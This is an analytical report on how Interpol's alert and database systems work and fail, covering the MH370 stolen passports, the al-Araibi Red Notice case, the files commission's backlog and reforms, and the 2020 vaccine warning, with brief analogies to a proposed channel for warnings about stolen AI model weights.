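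The central desk may cost less than the staff needed in member countries. Each member needs someone to answer, and keeping one post staffed around the clock in each of ten countries would take about 55 people. Governments can reduce that number by giving the job to an office that already works at night, such as a police operations room or a national cyber centre. They would then have to make sure its staff knew what to do with an unfamiliar kind of alert.

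Noble argued that the money was well spent, citing a University of Texas study that put the gain from Interpol's counter-terrorism work at about $200 for every dollar spent. This is weak evidence for the value of round-the-clock staffing, because the figure covers far more than the desk and any such estimate depends on guesses about attacks that did not happen.

Governments can improvise a conference call within hours if their officials already know one another. Otherwise, they first have to find the right office, check that the caller is genuine, agree on a language and decide who may see the information. A standing desk settles most of this beforehand. A message on I-24/7 comes from an authorised user, the officer who receives it can search the databases at once, and existing rules set out when that officer may publish an alert at night.

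Staff also stay in practice because they handle cases involving fugitives, missing children and stolen passports every day. An AI emergency channel might carry only a few serious alerts a year, so its officers would need regular exercises, or some routine work to share, to remember the procedure when a real warning came.

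## The stolen passports on flight MH370 and what countries do with shared information

Searching Interpol's databases requires no staff on duty in Lyon, but someone at a border or an airport has to run the search. On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing with 239 people on board and disappeared. Two passengers had boarded with passports stolen in Thailand, one Austrian and one Italian. Both passports were in Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents, one since 2012 and the other since 2013. INTERPOL (2014) announced the next day that no country had checked either passport against the database before the flight.

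Nobody has shown that the stolen passports had anything to do with the loss of the aircraft. Within three days, Interpol's bureau in Tehran identified the two men who used them as Iranians aged 18 and 29. According to a second statement from INTERPOL (2014), they had left Iran legally, had no criminal record and had travelled to Kuala Lumpur on their own passports. By the end of the month, the usual explanation was that they were asylum seekers trying to reach Europe (Associated Press, *Interpol rejects Malaysian claim on passports*, Washington Examiner, 2014).

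### Who failed to check

The database held more than 40 million documents at the time, from 167 countries according to the Jamaica Observer (2014). Members searched it more than 800 million times in 2013, but three countries made about 60 per cent of the searches: the United States (238 million), Britain (140 million) and the United Arab Emirates (104 million).

In March 2014 Interpol said that fewer than 20 of its 190 members systematically checked travellers' passports against the database. Two months later, in *Airlines and governments share responsibility to stop stolen passports*, it put the number at fewer than ten, without explaining the difference. Although at least nine in ten members did not check systematically, Interpol estimated that only about four in ten international passengers went unscreened. This was presumably because some of the busiest countries did check.

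Malaysia was one of the countries that did not check passports against Interpol's database. Its interior minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, told parliament that searches were slow and caused airport delays, and that the database was "too large" for Malaysia's own system. Interpol answered that recent tests had produced results in 0.2 seconds. According to the Malay Mail (2014), Interpol added that Malaysian immigration had not checked any passenger's passport in 2014 before the flight, and it blamed only the immigration department.

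Interpol wrote in an article in May that no country alone could have stopped the two men, because they had entered Malaysia on valid passports and used the stolen ones only to board the plane, so a search on arrival would have found nothing. Malaysian officers might have caught them on the way out, if the men showed the stolen passports at exit control. Otherwise only the airline could have checked the stolen passports, and airlines could not yet search the database.

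### From the database to the border desk

Interpol launched the database in June 2002, and by January 2006 it held 10 million records from 93 countries, according to INTERPOL (2006). Only the country that issued a document can add it, as INTERPOL's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)* explains. An Italian passport stolen in Thailand therefore gets into the database only if its owner tells the Italian authorities and they report it. A search uses the document's number, type and issuing country. It does not need the traveller's name, so it raises fewer political questions than a request to arrest someone.

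Searches run over I-24/7. Since 2005 Interpol has offered two tools for border posts, a mobile one called MIND and a fixed one called FIND. FIND is a web service that a country can build into its own border software, so officers don't have to open a separate system and retype the passport number.

Screening can also begin before the traveller reaches the airport. Many governments collect passenger data from airlines in advance, and INTERPOL's *Collaboration with the UN Countering Terrorist Travel Programme* describes how government systems can compare that data with Interpol's records in real time. Interpol's I-Checkit service lets airlines submit passport numbers when customers book, and sends any match to the police. AirAsia became the first airline to adopt it, in May 2014. According to INTERPOL (2026), its members approved an agreement with the European Union in December 2026 that provides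 a legal framework for exchanging information with ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system.

Use of the database has grown about fivefold since the flight. The figures for 2024, the latest full year, come from INTERPOL's annual report.

| | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents listed | over 40 million | 133 million |
| Searches in the year | over 800 million | 3.99 billion |
| Matches in the year | over 60,000 | 272,306 |
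| Searches per match | about 13,000 | about 14,600 |

Matches have grown almost as fast as searches, so the additional checks seem to be finding listed documents at nearly the old rate, though this is partly because the list is longer. Some matches probably involve innocent people, since travelling on a passport that you reported lost and later found also sets off an alert. Interpol warns travellers that the passport will be confiscated and they will not be able to make the trip.

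The worldwide total is a poor guide to how many countries check routinely, since a few large ones could account for most of it, as they did in 2013. Figures for individual countries are more useful. Mongolian officials made 182 searches in 2023, or about one every two days. After Mongolia connected FIND to its passenger-data system, the count for 2025 had reached 3.1 million by 1 July, according to an INTERPOL presentation. Matches rose from one to 22, which is few for so many searches, but the searches now run automatically.

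Training helps too, though on a smaller scale. Interpol ran its first mentoring programmes for national bureaus in the Pacific in 2024, and searches there rose by 63.5 per cent in a year.

### What an audit found in Washington

A computer can easily check a passport number, but an alert about a person takes more work because staff at the national bureau often have to read it, translate it and enter it in their own country's police systems. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General examined how well the American bureau did this in *The United States National Central Bureau of INTERPOL* (2009).

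The bureau was well equipped by most standards, with a budget of $24.5 million, 65 full-time posts, another 24 people on loan from police agencies and a call centre open around the clock. The auditors still found that it had not given American police agencies information about stolen and lost travel documents. Part of the reason was that Interpol's rules did not allow countries to copy the list into national databases, because the issuing country could then no longer update a record automatically or learn when someone had viewed it.

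The auditors checked American systems for a sample of notices and diffusions. Of 52 foreign alerts that qualified for the FBI's national database, which police consult during traffic stops and arrests, 45 were missing. Staff wrongly believed they needed the suspect's height, weight and hair colour, when a photograph or fingerprints would have been enough. Of 92 that qualified for the border system, 21 were missing, and nobody could explain why.

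Many of the alerts that did reach the border system arrived late. The bureau's policy required staff to enter them immediately. Of the 71 records that the auditors timed, however, staff entered only 31 per cent within a day and took more than 30 days to enter over 40 per cent. Officials blamed a growing workload, limited resources and translation. The auditors also blamed the practice of copying the information by hand, field by field.

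The auditors discovered another fault by accident. The bureau believed it could reach its 66 liaison offices in states, territories and large cities through secure email. When the auditors used that network to send a questionnaire, 25 of the offices did not receive it. The bureau had not known about the problem because it did not ask for receipts. Some of the questionnaires eventually went by fax.

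In one case, a foreign bureau circulated a diffusion for a person wanted for homicide and attempted homicide. American officers encountered the suspect but did not arrest them. When the foreign bureau asked why, its counterpart in Washington did not know that at least three federal agencies were already working on the case.

The auditors chose their sample by judgement rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for all the alerts the bureau received. The findings are also 17 years old. A later page from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Information Sharing Resources and Initiatives*, describes wider links between American police networks and Interpol's databases. The inspector general's later *Audit of the INTERPOL Washington, the U.S. National Central Bureau's OA/Envoy System* (2025) covered only information security. Even so, if a bureau with almost 90 people could lose alerts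 in these ways, a bureau with a handful of officers and no night shift probably can too.

### Standards that each bureau checks for itself

Interpol has had written standards for national bureaus since at least 2004. Its *National Central Bureau Quality Standards* (2018), a General Assembly resolution, replaced the old set after a consultation that began in 2016. The 2018 standards cover a bureau's status, functions, capabilities, activities and operating rules.

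Each bureau assesses itself once a year through an online form. The General Secretariat analyses the answers, visits bureaus that are struggling and can arrange help from other members. The resolution sets no penalty for a bureau that falls short.

Self-assessment can find problems that a bureau knows about and wants to fix. It would probably have missed the broken email links in Washington, because officials there thought the links worked. Governments may also overstate problems to get money for their bureaus, or understate them to look competent.

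Compliance with the standards was on the agenda when the heads of the bureaus met in 2026. Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza told them that "a gap anywhere is a vulnerability everywhere", Security on Screen reported. Members endorsed revised standards that December, but the announcement carried by LiveNews.co.nz does not describe the changes. The most useful change would be an outside test, such as an unannounced message at night that a bureau has to acknowledge and pass on to a police station.

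### The estimate of $200 for every dollar

Ronald Noble defended Interpol's spending by citing *An Evaluation of Interpol's Cooperative-Based Counterterrorism Linkages* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2011). The economists used data on arrests and on member countries' use of Interpol's services to estimate what those countries would have lost without its help in catching terrorists. Across 12 scenarios with different assumptions, the ratio of benefits to costs averaged about 200.

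With a ratio that high, the benefits could be a tenth of the estimate and each dollar would still return $20. But averaging 12 scenarios does not remove an error they all share. The number of arrests that depended on Interpol is the hardest thing to know. The American audit gives reason for caution, because FBI and drug enforcement agents often contacted foreign police directly instead of going through the bureau. The bureau also did not learn how its cases ended, so it could not measure its own effect.

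In a later study of border checks, *INTERPOL's surveillance network in curbing transnational terrorism*, Gardeazabal and Sandler (2014) estimated how many transnational attacks the countries that adopted MIND or FIND would have suffered without them. They concluded that adopters had fewer attacks than they otherwise would have. This comes closer to testing whether using the databases matters, but countries choose when to adopt such tools, and a government worried enough about terrorism to connect its border posts may also be tightening security in other ways. Statistical methods can adjust for measurable differences, but an unrecorded change in police work could still explain part of the result.

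*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and the studies that did exist did not consistently show benefits. Interpol's databases are plausibly worth far more than they cost, since they are cheap and even one attack is expensive, but the figure of 200 is too uncertain to use in planning another network.

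### Connection without a duty to act

Malaysia had access to the database in 2014 but did not use it, and Interpol could not order Malaysian immigration officers to search it. International aviation standards came closer to imposing a duty to search, since they require airlines to take precautions so that passengers carry the right documents, and require governments to assist the airlines. But the passages Interpol quotes do not mention checking a list of stolen passports.

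The connection did make the failure visible, because Interpol's system records searches. Within a day Interpol could report that no country had looked up either passport, and within three weeks it was criticising Malaysia by name. Public embarrassment is a weak sanction, and in this case it came after the plane had disappeared, but Interpol could not have applied even that without the records.

The network worked much better once Interpol had a specific question for a particular office. Tehran's bureau identified the men in three days, although Iran was on poor terms with many of the countries that wanted the answer. The bureau was able to find out who they were, and worldwide attention to the case gave it a strong incentive to reply.

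A warning about stolen AI model weights would be more like the alerts in Washington than like a passport number, because somebody would have to read it and pass it on to the right data centres. Regular test messages would show whether a contact point could do that, provided that the data-centre operators also had to acknowledge them.

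## The arrest of Hakeem al-Araibi and how alerts are checked and withdrawn

On 27 November 2018, Hakeem al-Araibi, a 25-year-old footballer, flew from Melbourne to Bangkok with his wife for their honeymoon, and Thai officials detained him on arrival. Interpol had published a Red Notice for him at Bahrain's request. The stolen passports on flight MH370 had gone unnoticed because nobody searched the database. The alert for al-Araibi reached the right offices and officials acted on it, but under its own policy on refugees, Interpol should not have published it.

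Al-Araibi fled Bahrain in 2014, according to The Irish Times' *Thailand releases Bahraini footballer after extradition bid dropped*. He faced a ten-year prison sentence there after a trial in his absence, according to *Hakeem AlAraibi Released from Thailand after 76 Days of Detention* (2019) by the campaign group Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain. Bahrain accused him of attacking a police station, which he disputed. Australia gave him a permanent protection visa on 30 November 2017, almost a year before the notice.

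### Who knew that he was a refugee

Australia's Department of Home Affairs later released emails and a police chronology that record the case almost hour by hour. Times here are Australian unless stated otherwise.

Interpol published the Red Notice on 8 November, the same day al-Araibi got his Thai tourist visa. A deputy police commissioner agreed with a senator's suggestion that this was quite a coincidence, according to The New Daily's *Border Force chief admits 'human error' contributed to Hakeem al-Araibi detention* (2019).

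The national bureau in Canberra, which is part of the Australian Federal Police, received the notice the next day in a routine list and forwarded it to the Australian Border Force. The police cannot look up visas, so they rely on border officers to compare each notice with immigration records and email the bureau when they find a match, stating the type of visa. On 22 November, the last of the 14 days their own standard allowed, border officers put al-Araibi on the airport watch list, but nobody sent the email. In evidence in the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Additional estimates 2018–19* (2019), the Border Force's commissioner, Michael Outram, said his agency handled about 600 Interpol notifications a month, largely by hand.

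Al-Araibi reached passport control in Melbourne at 12.08 p.m. on 27 November and triggered the watch-list alert. Border officers asked the Canberra bureau whether they had legal power to stop him. Australia had issued no warrant for him, so they let him leave.

Shortly after 3 p.m. the bureau followed its standard procedure and informed both Thailand, where he was heading, and Bahrain, the source of the notice. It still did not know about his visa. The message arrived almost six hours before he landed, according to Arab News' *Australia police* (2019), so he was probably already on the nine-hour flight.

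Bahrain replied that al-Araibi was travelling on a fraudulent passport. An officer at the bureau asked Home Affairs about this at 9.06 the next morning. Home Affairs replied within an hour that he had a genuine Australian document and a protection visa. But the officer had gone home and did not return to work for several days, so the reply went unread, as SBS News' *'Human error'* reported.

The same branch of Home Affairs wrote again that morning to ask for a version of the Red Notice that it could disclose. According to the police chronology, the purpose was visa cancellation, so officials were at least considering whether Bahrain's notice could count against the protection Australia had given him from Bahrain.

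| Office | Knew about the Red Notice | Knew that he was a refugee |
|---|---|---|
| Home Affairs visa staff | By 28 November | From 2017, when Australia granted the visa |
| Australian Border Force | From 9 November | Could see it from 22 November |
| National bureau in Canberra | From 9 November | From the evening of 29 November |
| Thai government | By 27 November | From 29 November, according to Australia |
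| Interpol's General Secretariat | By 8 November | From 30 November |

Interpol's lawyers learned from the media that al-Araibi might be a refugee, and in the early hours of 30 November they wrote to the bureau in Canberra to ask. Home Affairs confirmed his visa that afternoon. It allowed the bureau to tell Interpol's lawyers but not the other member countries, which include Bahrain, and the lawyers respected this restriction. The bureau passed on the information at 3.03 p.m. Nine and a half hours later, at 12.34 a.m., Interpol told all its members that it was cancelling the notice.

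Outram apologised for the missing email but did not accept that it had necessarily led to the arrest, because Bahrain and Thailand had also been in direct contact. He may be right, but police told the senators that they would have contacted Interpol immediately had they known, and Interpol needed less than ten hours to remove the notice once it had confirmation. If the email had been sent on 22 November, Interpol would very probably have removed the notice before al-Araibi went to the airport. Bahrain could still have asked Thailand to arrest him, but without Interpol's support.

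### Seventy-three more days in detention

The cancellation went out at 8.34 on a Friday evening, Bangkok time, and Interpol's contact database listed the Thai bureau as normally closed at weekends. Canberra sent the bureau a second message two hours later. On Saturday, Thai immigration officials could not reach the bureau to confirm the cancellation, so they got confirmation from Australian officials in Bangkok.

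Al-Araibi had a seat on a flight back to Melbourne that day but did not board it, because the Thai authorities had taken him to the immigration police headquarters for further investigation.

The closed office caused a delay of less than a day. A separate legal process then kept al-Araibi in Thailand. On 11 December a Bangkok court ordered his detention for 60 days. Bahrain made its formal extradition request on 28 January 2019, and on 4 February he appeared in court in shackles and learned that his lawyers had until 5 April to file an objection. Thai prosecutors dropped the case on 11 February. Human Rights Watch (2019) attributed his release to global pressure from athletes, sports federations and rights groups. The heads of FIFA, football's governing body, and the International Olympic Committee had publicly called for his release.

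Thailand held al-Araibi for 76 days, 73 of them after Interpol had cancelled the notice. Once a Thai court had ordered his detention, Bahrain no longer needed the notice.

### The refugee policy and its weak point

Interpol's executive committee approved its refugee policy in June 2014, and the General Assembly adopted it in 2017. Under the policy, Interpol generally refuses a Red Notice or diffusion if it has confirmation that the person is a refugee or asylum-seeker, the request comes from the country where the person fears persecution, and the grant of asylum was not a political act against that country.

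Al-Araibi's case met these conditions, but Interpol did not have confirmation of his refugee status. According to Interpol's announcement at the time, the 2017 resolution only encourages members to tell Interpol whom they have recognised as refugees. Australian law did not require Home Affairs to share this information even with the Australian police.

Countries have good reasons not to send Interpol a full list of refugees. Refugees may not want their names held by an organisation that their persecutors belong to, and Australia's refusal to let Interpol share al-Araibi's status shows that governments have the same worry. Each country could instead check new notices against its own asylum records and report only the matches. Australia had such a procedure, but it allowed two weeks for a check that was needed on the first day, and then relied on one person to send an email.

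The campaign group Fair Trials wrote to Australia's home affairs minister on 12 December 2018, accusing the police of having known about the refugee policy, according to SBS News' *Australia knew Hakeem Al-Araibi Interpol red notice was invalid, watchdog claims*. The police replied that they had not known about the visa. Both can be true. A simple fix may be for a bureau that knows the policy to ask about a traveller's status before it alerts the country that wants him.

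The Border Force changed its procedure afterwards. Staff now review the emails before they go out and check at each shift handover that someone has dealt with every alert. Officers who stop a traveller at an airport must now tell the bureau which visa the person holds. These steps would probably have caught the mistake, but they still depend on people passing information between separate computer systems.

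The policy is also meant to stop criminals from hiding behind refugee status. Member countries should search Interpol's databases when they examine an asylum claim. If Interpol refuses an alert because the person is a refugee, it may send the accusations to the country of asylum so that the country can reconsider the person's refugee status. The European Criminal Bar Association, a group of defence lawyers, objects in *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) that this could pressure a country to withdraw protection because of unverified claims.

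### What the review task force checks

Interpol created the review task force in 2016. The task force's lawyers, police officers and operations specialists first check whether a request has enough information to identify the person, the necessary court details and a proper purpose. They also check whether it complies with Article 2 of Interpol's constitution, on human rights, and use the predominance test to check whether it complies with the neutrality rule.

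Interpol describes a two-stage process. In the first stage, staff screen each request with software that flags possible problems. They consider the political situation, such as a recent change of power or a dispute between two member countries, and look for other warning signs in Interpol's files and outside sources. If they have doubts, they investigate further, and may ask the requesting bureau for more court documents or ask another country why it refused to extradite the same person.

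This works best when the problem is visible in the request or in public information. According to the Australian chronology, Interpol's staff did not know that al-Araibi was a refugee when they considered Bahrain's request. They may have had other reasons to hesitate, however. The cancellation message cited the neutrality rule as well as Article 2, which suggests that staff could have questioned the political side of the case without knowing about the visa. But the message may only have used standard wording for refugees.

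Since 2018 the task force has also been rechecking existing Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions, including those from before 2016. If new information raises doubts about an alert, staff can hide the alert from members while they look into it.

### What members see before the review ends

Other members cannot see a Red Notice request during the review, but they can immediately see most other alerts, such as a Yellow Notice for a missing child, with a warning attached.

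A wanted-person diffusion also seeks an arrest. It stays out of the searchable databases until the task force approves it, but the other bureaus receive it at once by email, with a warning that it is subject to legal review and the General Secretariat has not authorised it. If the task force later rejects the diffusion, Interpol writes to ask every bureau that received it to update its records.

The bar association does not think an email warning protects anyone. By the time the task force rejects a diffusion, police may have arrested the person or copied their details into a national system. The association wants Interpol to hold back all wanted-person diffusions until it has reviewed them, or at least those from countries with a record of breaking the rules.

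Delay can also do harm. A bureau may send a diffusion because a murder suspect is about to board a plane, and a review that takes days would be useless. The association's narrower proposal seems the better compromise, since it would slow down only the bureaus that have given Interpol a reason to distrust them. A rule for all bureaus would need a reviewer on duty at all hours who had the power to clear urgent requests quickly.

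### Refusals and cancellations in 2024

Interpol refused or cancelled 2,462 Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions in 2024. Nyman Gibson Miralis set out the published figures, which cover four colours.

| Notices and diffusions | Article 2, human rights | Article 3, neutrality | Other reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 111 | 194 | 2,157 | 2,462 |
| Blue | 8 | 15 | 223 | 246 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 105 | 109 |
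| Green | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

At most one in eight of the failed cases in the red category involved human rights or neutrality. The others failed for reasons such as missing information or a requesting country that did not cooperate. Some of these cases may still have been abusive, since a government with a weak case has little to gain by answering questions about it.

Dividing these figures by the number of new notices would not give an accurate error rate, because the figures include alerts from earlier years that the task force rechecked. They also leave out deletions that the files commission ordered and improper requests that nobody detected, such as the one behind al-Araibi's notice, which was still undetected in late November 2018.

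### What deletion leaves behind

Interpol removes a cancelled Red Notice from its own databases immediately. It sends members a list of deleted Red Notices every 24 hours and a separate weekly list of deletions that the files commission ordered. It asks members to update their national records, which it cannot access or correct itself.

A country that copies alerts into its national systems by hand, as the American bureau did in 2009, also has to remove them by hand. Officials who are slow to enter alerts may be just as slow to remove them, and an innocent person may discover only at the next border that an alert is still in the system. Interpol can issue a certificate confirming that there is no longer a Red Notice. If a country keeps stopping someone, Interpol reminds it that the notice is gone.

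Some records remain because a government wants to keep them. The country that requested the notice can leave the person on its own wanted list and ask other countries for an arrest directly or through a regional system. Interpol's decision does not affect the criminal case or bind foreign courts. According to the bar association, the EU's Court of Justice has held that judges may consider the files commission's decisions but do not have to follow them.

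A false AI warning would be harder to undo in one respect, because private companies might already have acted on it. A data-centre operator that has shut down a customer's servers needs to hear about the withdrawal as quickly as it heard about the alert, so sending the correction only to governments would not be enough, particularly at a weekend.

### Complaints to the files commission

The files commission, formally the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, has seven members, elected by the General Assembly. One of its two chambers supervises how Interpol handles personal data, and the other, the Requests Chamber, decides individual cases.

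The commission first decides whether a request is admissible, which should take no more than a month. It then asks the General Secretariat whether Interpol has any data on the person. If Interpol does, and the person wants the data deleted, the commission questions the national bureau that supplied it. From the date a request becomes admissible, the commission has four months to decide on access and nine months to decide on correction or deletion. It can extend both limits in exceptional cases.

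It often misses these deadlines. In 2024, 70 per cent of access requests took more than four months and 30 per cent of deletion requests took more than nine, according to the Red Notice Law Journal. The number of admissible requests grew from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, the highest ever.

The commission also completed a record 2,717 requests that year, 21 per cent more than in 2023. McHenry and Kamara (2025) gave these figures to the General Assembly in November 2025, in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*. McHenry said the backlog was still very large and she expected the delays for 2025 to be even worse, partly because the number of cases was still rising. She hoped for an improvement in 2026 because four new staff had started in September and October 2025.

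The commission found the data non-compliant in about 60 per cent of its decisions on deletion requests. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so this does not mean that 60 per cent of all Red Notices are improper. The figure also includes cases that the commission decided against a national bureau because the bureau never replied. In the harder cases, which the members discuss in session, they found 65 per cent of the data compliant.

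The commission can decide whether data complies with Interpol's rules, but not whether someone is guilty, whether the evidence is genuine or whether a country's courts are fair. Many applicants expect it to have broader powers. An accountant facing an invented fraud charge cannot ask it to find that the fraud never happened. The accountant has to show that the case breaks one of Interpol's rules, for example because it is mainly political or because the bureau's account is too vague.

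Nine months is too long for someone in detention to wait for a decision, and al-Araibi was free in less than three. The commission can order Interpol to block data while a case is pending, and in an emergency this temporary block may matter more than the final decision.

### The Moldovan investigation

Al-Araibi was a real refugee, but Interpol did not learn of his status in time. An investigation in Moldova concerns the opposite problem, in which valid notices were allegedly removed for money.

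In June 2024 Moldovan anti-corruption prosecutors, working with British, French and American investigators, carried out searches and detained four people. The prosecutors suspected that people wanted abroad had paid intermediaries to bribe Moldovan officials. They said the scheme helped those people obtain asylum or refugee status, which they could then use to have their Red Notices blocked or deleted. These are allegations, and the suspects are presumed innocent.

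Whatever the courts decide, the alleged method would exploit a weakness. INTERPOL says it does not intervene in asylum decisions, and that it deletes the home country's alerts once a member country confirms that the person is a refugee. A corrupt official in one country could therefore get an alert removed for all 196 members by falsely confirming that someone is a refugee.

Interpol cannot easily close this gap without putting people like al-Araibi at risk. If it questioned every confirmation, a real refugee could spend weeks in detention while staff in Lyon investigated the country that had granted protection. As a more limited safeguard, Interpol could block the notice at once but delay permanent deletion until a second office in the same country had confirmed the person's status. Staff could also look for patterns, such as several wanted people gaining protection in a country where they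 had never lived.

### Changes to the commission's statute

In 2025 Interpol began reviewing the commission's statute and expects the review to take two to three years. The General Assembly adopted the first changes that November.

The commission must now forward every admissible request to the General Secretariat, which has 45 days to say whether it is processing data about the applicant. Bromund and colleagues welcome the deadline, because some replies took as long as six months in 2024. But they worry about another new rule, which applies when the General Secretariat is already checking whether the data complies with Interpol's rules. The commission must then wait for the result before it can decide, and the check has no firm deadline.

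They give the example of someone arrested on an old Red Notice who is about to be extradited. If the commission has to wait for the General Secretariat, its power to block the notice temporarily could be useless when it is most urgently needed. The bar association reads the new statute more favourably. Because Interpol proposed restricting the temporary power and then dropped the idea, the association believes the commission can still block data while the staff review it, and wants Interpol to state this on its website. The text seems to support the association's reading better, since the statute still allows such measures "at any time during the proceedings", but the commission will have to show that it is willing to use them.

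The assembly also let the commission dismiss a request if the applicant seriously abuses the process. McHenry and Kamara said that applicants, their representatives and members of national bureaus had all apparently committed misconduct, which could include submitting false documents. The commission can now report strong suspicions of misconduct to the General Secretariat, which may refer them to national police. The commission can also report intimidation of applicants, but Bromund and colleagues point out that the statute specifies no penalty for a country that threatens them.

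Another dispute concerns people who write to the commission because they expect a notice. Interpol used to block incoming data in many of these cases until the commission had ruled. According to its website, the commission now only passes the information to the General Secretariat, unless the person makes a separate request about their data. The bar association argues that people will have to keep applying in the hope of detecting a notice when it arrives, which would add to the backlog.

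### What the defence lawyers want

The bar association's main complaint is that applicants cannot answer the case against them. A national bureau can often tell roughly what the applicant has alleged from the questions the commission asks it. But the applicant usually first sees the bureau's replies in the final decision, even when the bureau does not object to disclosing them.

The association proposes a fixed exchange in which the applicant makes a submission, the bureau responds and the applicant replies before the commission decides. A bureau that wanted to keep something secret would have to explain why and normally provide a summary. If it could do neither, the commission would give the material little weight. In March 2026 the association and Lawyers Against Transnational Repression made a similar case in their *Call for contributions from civil society concerning draft amendments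 to the Statute*.

McHenry accepts part of the argument. She told the assembly that bureaus ask for secrecy much more often than applicants do, that these requests delay cases and that bureaus need to give the commission better reasons for them. But she also defended secrecy in principle, because police work sometimes requires it. Without it, a bureau might have to reveal an informant or an unfinished investigation to the person it is trying to catch. The proposed summaries would address much of this concern. Showing applicants material that the bureau has already agreed to disclose would carry almost no risk, and it could save time if fewer people then asked the commission to reconsider its decisions.

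The association wants Interpol to block a Red Notice temporarily as soon as the person named in it applies for asylum. The 2014 refugee policy mentions asylum-seekers, but the association says that in practice notices remain in place until a country grants refugee status, and that some applicants face detention or extradition in the meantime. It also wants the policy to cover former refugees who have become citizens, and people who have a weaker form of protection because they would face serious harm at home.

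The case for protecting former refugees is strong, because the government they fled is no less dangerous to them once they have a new passport. Blocking every notice against someone who applies for asylum is riskier, because anyone can apply, including a murderer, and even a hopeless claim would help a fugitive. Interpol could block notices only when officials in the country of asylum say the claim is serious, but that would again give one country's officials the power that prosecutors say people bought in Moldova.

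The association also wants Interpol to delete a notice when a court has refused extradition on fundamental grounds, such as political persecution. A refusal now often leads only to a note on the file, and the person may have to fight the same case again in the next country. The commission already gives more weight to a refusal on human rights grounds than to one based on a missing treaty or an expired time limit. A binding rule would let a court in one country end the use of Interpol's channels everywhere.

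Interpol has not rejected these ideas outright. By early April 2026 it had held three public consultations on the commission's statute, which *GYH Contributes to CCF Statute Review* (Bromund, 2026) called a sign that it was increasingly willing to listen to practitioners. INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026) opened another in July. McHenry said everyone agreed that the statute should be improved and the commission kept independent, but that they might not agree on what independence meant in practice. All seven seats on the commission were due for election at the Hong Kong assembly, and the candidates came from the member countries whose data the commission reviews.

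## The 2020 vaccine warning and the notices that report threats

On 2 December 2020 Interpol sent its 194 member countries an Orange Notice to warn them that organised criminals would target COVID-19 vaccines, which were close to approval and worldwide distribution. Unlike the Red Notice for al-Araibi, which was a request to other countries to arrest one man, this notice was about a type of crime.

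According to INTERPOL's announcement, the notice covered the falsification, theft and illegal advertising of COVID-19 and flu vaccines. It gave examples of people who had advertised, sold or administered fake ones. To help police recognise fakes, it also included pictures of the genuine products and details of authorised shipping methods, which pharmaceutical companies had provided.

The warning was mostly a forecast. Secretary General Jürgen Stock had argued in November that high demand and short supply would make the vaccines "liquid gold" for organised crime, as OCCRP's *COVID-19 Vaccine Could Become Liquid Gold for Criminals* (2020) reported. Interpol had also updated its guidance on the threat in November, according to HSToday, and IBM had just uncovered a worldwide phishing campaign linked to the vaccine.

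The public announcement also said that Interpol's cybercrime unit had examined 3,000 websites linked to online pharmacies suspected of selling illicit medicines and found phishing, malware or other cyber threats on about 1,700. This was a good reason not to buy medicine from such sites, but it was not evidence of how many fake vaccines were in circulation.

### The arrests in South Africa and China

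On 3 March 2021, INTERPOL (2021) announced that police had seized fake vaccines in South Africa and China "following a global alert", and that the arrests came "just weeks after" the Orange Notice. In South Africa, however, the seizure and arrests came before the notice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2020 | A Chinese criminal group ships about 600 fake doses abroad |
| 19 November 2020 | South African police raid a warehouse in Germiston, near Johannesburg |
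| 2 December 2020 | Interpol announces the Orange Notice |
| December 2020 | Chinese police arrest the group's leader |
| By 29 December 2020 | Interpol publishes a Purple Notice on the method used in South Africa |
| 1 February 2021 | Chinese state media report more than 80 arrests |
| 3 March 2021 | Interpol links both cases to its warning |

SowetanLIVE's *Interpol warns of fake vaccines targeting the desperate in SA* (2020) gives the date of the raid. Police found about 400 ampoules, or 2,400 doses, along with counterfeit masks worth six million rand. The sellers had advertised on the Chinese app WeChat, and the import papers described the vaccines as cosmetic injections. In TimesLIVE's *Police release details of fake Covid-19 vaccine bust at Gauteng warehouse* (2021), a police spokeswoman said the provincial organised-crime unit had received information about people smuggling and storing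 vaccines, and had watched the premises before the raid.

The warning cannot have caused that raid, because it was sent 13 days later. The raid may have been one of the cases that prompted the warning. Interpol's guidance in November could have made South African officers more alert, but in their account the police mention only the information they received.

The Chinese case is less clear, because the leader was arrested after the warning. Interpol told reporters that the South African seizure had led to the identification of the Chinese network, according to ARY News' *Hundreds of fake COVID-19 vaccines seized in South Africa*. If so, police found the network through an ordinary raid and the cooperation that followed, which Interpol says its programme on illicit goods supported. The Institute for Security Studies' *Fake COVID-19 vaccines seized in SA just the start for Africa* considers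 it unclear whether the two cases were connected. The known shipment of 600 doses could account for only a quarter of what police found in Germiston, although the group may have sent others.

Interpol's version spread anyway. Health Policy Watch's *Fake COVID Vaccine Distribution Network In China Dismantled After Interpol Alert* said that South African police had seized the vials in November 2020 "as a result of INTERPOL warnings".

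In 2021 the Philippine medicines regulator cited Interpol's announcement of 2 December 2020 when it advised the public to be careful about buying vaccines and test kits online (FDA Philippines, 2021). Police forces may also have briefed customs officers or inspected more parcels because of the notice, but Interpol's account of its success in March gave no example of this.

The warning proved reasonably accurate. An Interpol spokesperson told TIME that the South African shipment was the first confirmed case of fake vaccines smuggled between continents, and by March members were also reporting scams aimed at nursing homes. Later in 2021, Interpol issued another alert, this time about fraudsters who targeted governments with vaccine scams.

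### Warning and asking for action

Orange and Purple Notices differ from Red Notices in what the sender must show and what recipients must do. The conditions below come from INTERPOL's rules on data processing.

| | Red | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of recipients | Find a person and restrict their freedom, so that another country can seek extradition | Take "appropriate measures" under their own laws | Watch for a criminal method, or send information about similar crimes |
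| What the sender needs | An arrest warrant or equivalent court decision | A judgement that the threat is imminent | Knowledge of a distinctive method |
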